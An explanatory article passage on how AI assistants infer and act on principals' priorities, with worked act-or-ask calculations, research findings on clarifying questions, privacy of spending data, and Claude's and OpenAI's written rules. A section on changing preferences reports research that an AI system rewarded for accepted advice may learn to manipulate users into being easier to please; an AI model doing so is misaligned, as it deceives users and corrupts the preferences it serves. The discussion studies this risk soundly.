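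A filter like this can stop an assistant from applying a real preference in the wrong place, but it doesn't check whether the preference is real. If the assistant has stored "prefers cheap entertainment" after one skipped trip, the filter will probably let that through when the user asks about a party. Preventing this requires a stricter test before the assistant stores anything. Under the rule that Jiang and colleagues used to build their benchmark, a single skipped trip would fall far short of a lasting preference. But if the rule is too strict, the assistant may miss real preferences. If it waits for 20 purchases before drawing a conclusion, for example, it may never see enough holidays to learn what the user prefers.

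### Ignoring evidence that should count

An assistant can also be too cautious. Someone who has linked a bank account and asks whether they can afford a sofa expects the assistant to look at the account. If Maya, the nurse with the takeaways, has told the assistant she is saving for a flat, a list of £3,000 sofas that doesn't mention the flat would be a poor answer.

People seem to notice this kind of failure more easily than over-inference. Liu and colleagues asked two graduate students to judge answers to 100 of their scenarios. Both students caught 94.4% of the errors where the answer made too little use of the past, but on average they caught only 56.3% of the errors where it made too much. Two judges are weak evidence about people in general, and some of the errors they didn't flag may have been cases where they thought it reasonable to bring up the past.

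Language models were much worse than the students at noticing neglect. The best of the four models with published scores caught 63.9% of those errors. Across all 403 scenarios, the models labelled 26.6% of the answers that relied too little on the user's history as relying too much on it. Many developers use models as judges to score and improve their assistants. A developer who trusted such a mistaken score would make the assistant use personal information even less, when the user had wanted it to use more. OP-Bench also uses a model to score many of its answers, so some of those scores may be wrong too.

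Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation only slightly raised the share of errors the models caught, so finding the evidence wasn't their main difficulty. They were better at judging whether a preference applied at all, for example when it belonged to someone else or was out of date, than at judging how much it should count. Kimi K2.5, which caught the most errors, scored 72.9% on the first kind of question and 58.8% on the second. Maya's account would pose the second kind, because an assistant that correctly inferred that she likes takeaways would still have to decide how much weight to give them relative to the flat.

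## Deciding whether to act, ask or leave the inference unused

An assistant that has inferred a priority can act on it, ask the principal about it or leave it alone. The best choice depends on how likely the inference is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the food charity's director has asked her assistant to reorder parcels while she is busy. The assistant is 90% sure that she wants to keep buying from local farms, although a wholesaler is cheaper. Let *p* be the probability that the inference is right, *G* the gain from getting the order right, *L* the loss from getting it wrong, and *c* the cost of asking, which is mostly the director's time and attention. Acting without asking is worth, on average,

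*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If the director's answer is always correct, and the assistant can then do what she wants, asking is worth *G* − *c*. So asking beats acting when

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its full cost, which includes the gain the charity misses.

Suppose *p* = 0.9, *G* = 10 and *c* = 2. If the charity can cancel a wrong order for a small fee, *L* might be 5. The left side is then 1.5, so the assistant should place the order. If the supplier accepts no returns and *L* is 90, the left side is 10, so the assistant should ask, even though it is just as confident as in the first case.

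The assistant can also do nothing and let the director order the parcels herself, which counts as zero here. The table compares the three options.

| Loss if wrong | Act | Ask | Leave the inference unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 8 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 200 | −11 | 8 | 0 |

If the director is on holiday and interrupting her would cost 12, asking is worth −2. With a possible loss of 200, the assistant should then leave the order until she returns.

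*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to many possible preferences and questions. For each question, the assistant considers the possible answers, finds the best action after each one, and calculates how much better off the user would be on average than if it acted now. The improvement is zero if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. The assistant asks the question with the largest improvement if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

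In one test, an agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and could ask questions before predicting which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across all tests, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It did less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a guessing game with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero.

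### Wrong answers and false confidence

The simple rule assumes that the principal's answers are correct. But the director may misread the question, answer in a hurry or say what she thinks a responsible director would say. If her answer is right with probability *a* and the assistant follows it, asking is worth

*aG* − (1 − *a*)*L* − *c*

If the possible loss is 90 and answers are right 95% of the time, asking is worth 3, compared with 8 if answers were always right. If answers are right less than 92% of the time, asking is worse than doing nothing.

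The probability *p* is also uncertain. This doesn't affect a single decision if inferences the assistant calls 90% likely are right 90% of the time. But if they are right only 80% of the time and the possible loss is 5, the left side of the rule is 3, not 1.5, and the assistant should have asked. Such overconfidence is likely, given that Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen a model's ranges about 16-fold. Dong and colleagues found the models they tested reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals, but less so when diagnosing illnesses. An assistant should track how often its inferences are right.

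An answer may also be useful more than once. If the charity places the same order every month, asking once, at a cost of 2, could prevent an average loss of 1.5 a month, or 18 over a year.

### Limiting the number of questions

People soon tire of questions, and language models often ask poor ones. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (October 2026) tested agents that could interrupt a user only a few times. They gave eight models tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the users, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Each question used one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking.

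Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The table shows the effect of allowing fewer.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the better guide to the effect of limiting questions, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward. Asking questions added about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and agents limited to one question lost half of that gain.

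Some models asked much better questions than others. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Given the value Zhang and colleagues placed on users' attention, the three most efficient models did best when they asked two or three questions, and the other five did best when they asked one.

They also tried a version of the method from Dong and colleagues, which used slightly more attention than asking without limit and earned less reward. But this version compared the burden of a question with how much it would reveal about the user, rather than with how much the answer would improve the decision. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rough estimates of a question's value than against the rule itself.

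A limit on questions doesn't ensure that the agent learns what matters. In the shopping tasks, users held back 7.1 requirements on average, and even agents with no limit discovered only 31.1% of them. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that checked each question against the user's earlier answers. This reduced the demand on users' attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward, but in the shopping tasks the check sometimes treated options listed on a product page as preferences the shopper had already expressed. All the users were simulated, and the check's value depended on how much they volunteered, so the best limit for real people may differ.

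### Choosing the question

When an assistant may ask only one or two questions, it should offer the principal two affordable allocations on which the surviving explanations disagree.

Suppose the assistant has two explanations left for why the charity spends £500,000 on food and £300,000 on advice. Either the charity values food more, meaning it wants to spend £5 on food for every £3 on advice, or it keeps whatever split it had last year. The table lists three questions and the answer each explanation predicts.

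| Question | If the charity values food more | If it keeps last year's split |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want to repeat last year's budget? | Yes | Yes |
| How should we divide an extra £10,000? | £6,250 to food, £3,750 to advice | £6,250 to food, £3,750 to advice |
| If last year's budget had been £400,000 for each service, would you keep it or move £100,000 from advice to food? | Move the money | Keep the budget |

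Only the last question distinguishes between the explanations. Both options cost £800,000 and put at least £400,000 into food, as the grant requires. The assistant should also say that the money would pay for 16,000 parcels and 4,000 cases if she keeps the budget, or 20,000 parcels and 3,000 cases if she moves the money.

The director may choose to move the money just because she recognises last year's real figures. Suppose her answer matches the true explanation 80% of the time, and the assistant initially thought the two explanations equally likely. If she says she would move the money, the assistant should be 80% confident that the charity values food more. If she says she would keep the budget, the assistant should suspect habit, but it still won't know what split she would prefer. It would then have to ask how she would divide the money if she were starting a new charity.

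The order of questions matters too. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 7B, to ask general questions before specific ones. They started with complete descriptions of people's taste in films and removed one detail at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each missing detail, a larger model wrote a question that would recover it. Gemma learned to ask these questions in reverse order, starting with subjects such as genre and decade, then moving on to directors and visual style, and leaving special effects and humour until late.

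After asking a simulated user up to ten questions, the trained model pieced together a description much closer to the true one than the untrained model's. Scores rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, which both measure how closely the wording of two texts matches. These scores don't show that the model would recommend better films, and ten questions is far more than most users would answer about a budget. But starting with general questions makes sense for the charity, because the exact weights on food and advice are worth asking about only if somebody chose the split deliberately.

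### What spending can expose

The act-or-ask rule compares average gains and losses. An assistant could estimate those averages correctly and still harm its principal by exposing something private, by holding them to priorities they formed in hard times, or by changing what they want.

Transactions are a fairly weak guide to someone's general personality. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) combined about two million spending records with personality surveys from 2,193 account holders. Their predictions had an average correlation with the survey scores of only 0.15 for the five main personality traits, and 0.33 for materialism. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in the main traits and 11% in materialism. An assistant that told a user "you are an anxious person" on this basis would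 often be wrong.

A single payment can reveal sensitive personal information. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned that donations to churches or political parties may reveal religious or political beliefs. A psychiatrist's bill may reveal something about a person's health, and a regular fee may reveal trade union membership. EU law gives all this information extra protection.

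An assistant can often help without drawing the sensitive conclusion. To warn Maya, the nurse, that she may run short before payday, it only needs to know that £60 leaves her account every month, so it doesn't need to record that the money goes to a psychiatrist.

Keeping an inference hidden doesn't fully protect it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders who deal with a user's agent can work out some of the information it has about the user from its choices.

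People often accept inferences about themselves, but not for every use. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues reported how 18 regular ChatGPT users reacted to 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chats. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Even among the 166 inferences they rated as accurate, users considered 23 not worth the system knowing.

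The users' comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Who would use it, and for what | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Users resisted inferences about relationships most and inferences about interests least. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both surprising and intrusive, rating them 1.74 on average. Some wanted to correct mistakes, restrict who could use an inference or have it expire after the task that prompted it. One objected that the system had treated a single request as a lasting habit.

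These figures are rough because they come from only 18 participants, all in the United States and mostly familiar with AI. Inferences from spending might also be less welcome than inferences from chats, because ChatGPT users chose what to type, whereas most people don't think of paying a bill as telling their assistant anything. A joint account reveals things about a partner who may never have agreed to share them.

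### Priorities formed under hardship

Suppose a pensioner kept his heating off for ten winters because he couldn't afford it. He then inherits £40,000 but still sits indoors in his coat. His assistant knows he can now afford heating, so it concludes he doesn't much care about being warm and suggests investing the whole inheritance. If it asked him, he might well agree.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences *adaptive* when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing the change. The title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this unnoticed change from deliberately learning to want what is possible, as a failed musician might do by building a life around teaching.

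Martha Nussbaum, another philosopher, applied the idea to poverty and discrimination in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than the men and seemed to accept this as normal. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance is a poor measure of what people are owed, and proposes a list of things everyone should be able to have, including good health and shelter, whether or not they have learned to want them.

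An assistant that follows that list too strictly may nag. Some people live frugally because they value it, and it would be insulting to treat every frugal habit of someone who has been poor as damage. The pensioner's bank statement can't show whether he values frugality or is still living as he did when he was poor. The assistant could tell him what it would cost to heat the living room all winter, point out that he can now afford it, and suggest trying it for a week. If he still prefers to wear his coat, the assistant should drop the subject.

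An assistant should be particularly careful about treating low spending on food, heating or medical care as evidence of low priority, because doing so could keep someone in hardship after its original cause has gone.

### When advice changes the priorities

An assistant can change the priorities it is trying to measure. Suppose the food charity's assistant sends the trustees a monthly report that describes the families debt advice has saved from eviction, but gives only a total for food parcels. After a year, the trustees want to spend £400,000 on advice instead of £300,000. The assistant has led them to misallocate £100,000 if we judge by their old priorities, but has helped them find a better budget if we judge by their new ones.

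*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), presents a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change over time and an AI system's actions can affect how they change. They found that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. For example, a system rewarded whenever a user accepts its advice may earn more reward by making the user easier to please.

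Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences the system should serve, such as the person's initial preferences or those they have at the time. Each way either left room for unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be of much use. There may be no simple formula that solves the problem.

It can be fine for an assistant to change someone's mind. If the trustees learn that advice prevents more evictions than they thought, they have a good reason to spend more on it. The problem is the lopsided report, so the assistant should describe the results of both services in similar detail. It should also note which decisions followed its own suggestions, so that it doesn't later count them as independent evidence of what the trustees want.

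### The written rules for Claude and ChatGPT

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider what someone wants right now, the goals behind the request, and standards the person hasn't mentioned. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If Maya asked for a cheaper way to pay for her takeaways, Claude could mention that they conflict with her plan to save £250 a month, but it should still answer her question.

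Askell and colleagues tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity. Their "principals" include Anthropic and the business that offers the service, as well as the user. A bank that runs the assistant is therefore also a principal, and it may want to sell Maya a savings account she doesn't need.

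The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is an assistant that deletes every file after a user asks it to clean up their desktop. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for agents that the company added a month earlier. An agent should act only within a scope, including costs, that it has agreed with the user. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI's latest summary of changes to the *Model Spec*, from August 2026, mentions none to these rules.

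When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it said that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The charity's lopsided report might break this rule even if every sentence in it were true.

Anthropic's rule on when to ask, which refers to "genuine ambiguity", is mainly about *p*, while OpenAI's rule about irreversible actions is about *L*. An assistant needs to consider both. In the parcels example, the assistant was 90% sure, so there was little ambiguity, but it should still have asked if the loss from a mistake was 90.

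Neither company gives a numerical threshold for when a question is worth asking. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but say that clear rules make the most sense when mistakes are serious enough that predictability is critical. Spending a principal's money based on an inference seems to be such a case. A fixed rule could require approval for any purchase above a limit the principal has set, however confident the assistant is.

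Both documents state what the companies intend, but models don't always comply, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge about Claude. Users therefore also need a way to check the inferences.

### A record for each inference

An assistant that stores an inference should store its basis too. A bare note such as "values food over advice" invites the kind of over-inference that researchers have found in assistants with long-term memory. This is what a short record might contain for the food charity:

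| | |
|---|---|
| Inference | One more advice case is worth about four food parcels to the charity |
| Evidence | Last year's accounts: 20,000 parcels at £25 and 3,000 cases at £100, with £100,000 of unrestricted money added to the food grant |
| Rival explanations | The trustees kept the previous year's split; the grant raised food spending; the split was a compromise between trustees |
| Scope | Small changes to the food and advice budgets. Do not use it to decide whether to close a service, and do not share it with donors |
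| Expiry date | 31 March, when the budget year ends, or earlier if the grant ends or either unit cost changes by more than 10% |

The director should be able to read, correct and delete the record. Monteiro and colleagues found that people used the evidence behind an inference to decide what to correct and what to restrict. If the director remembers that the trustees never discussed the split, she can say so, and the assistant can stop using the four-parcel figure before it affects next year's budget.
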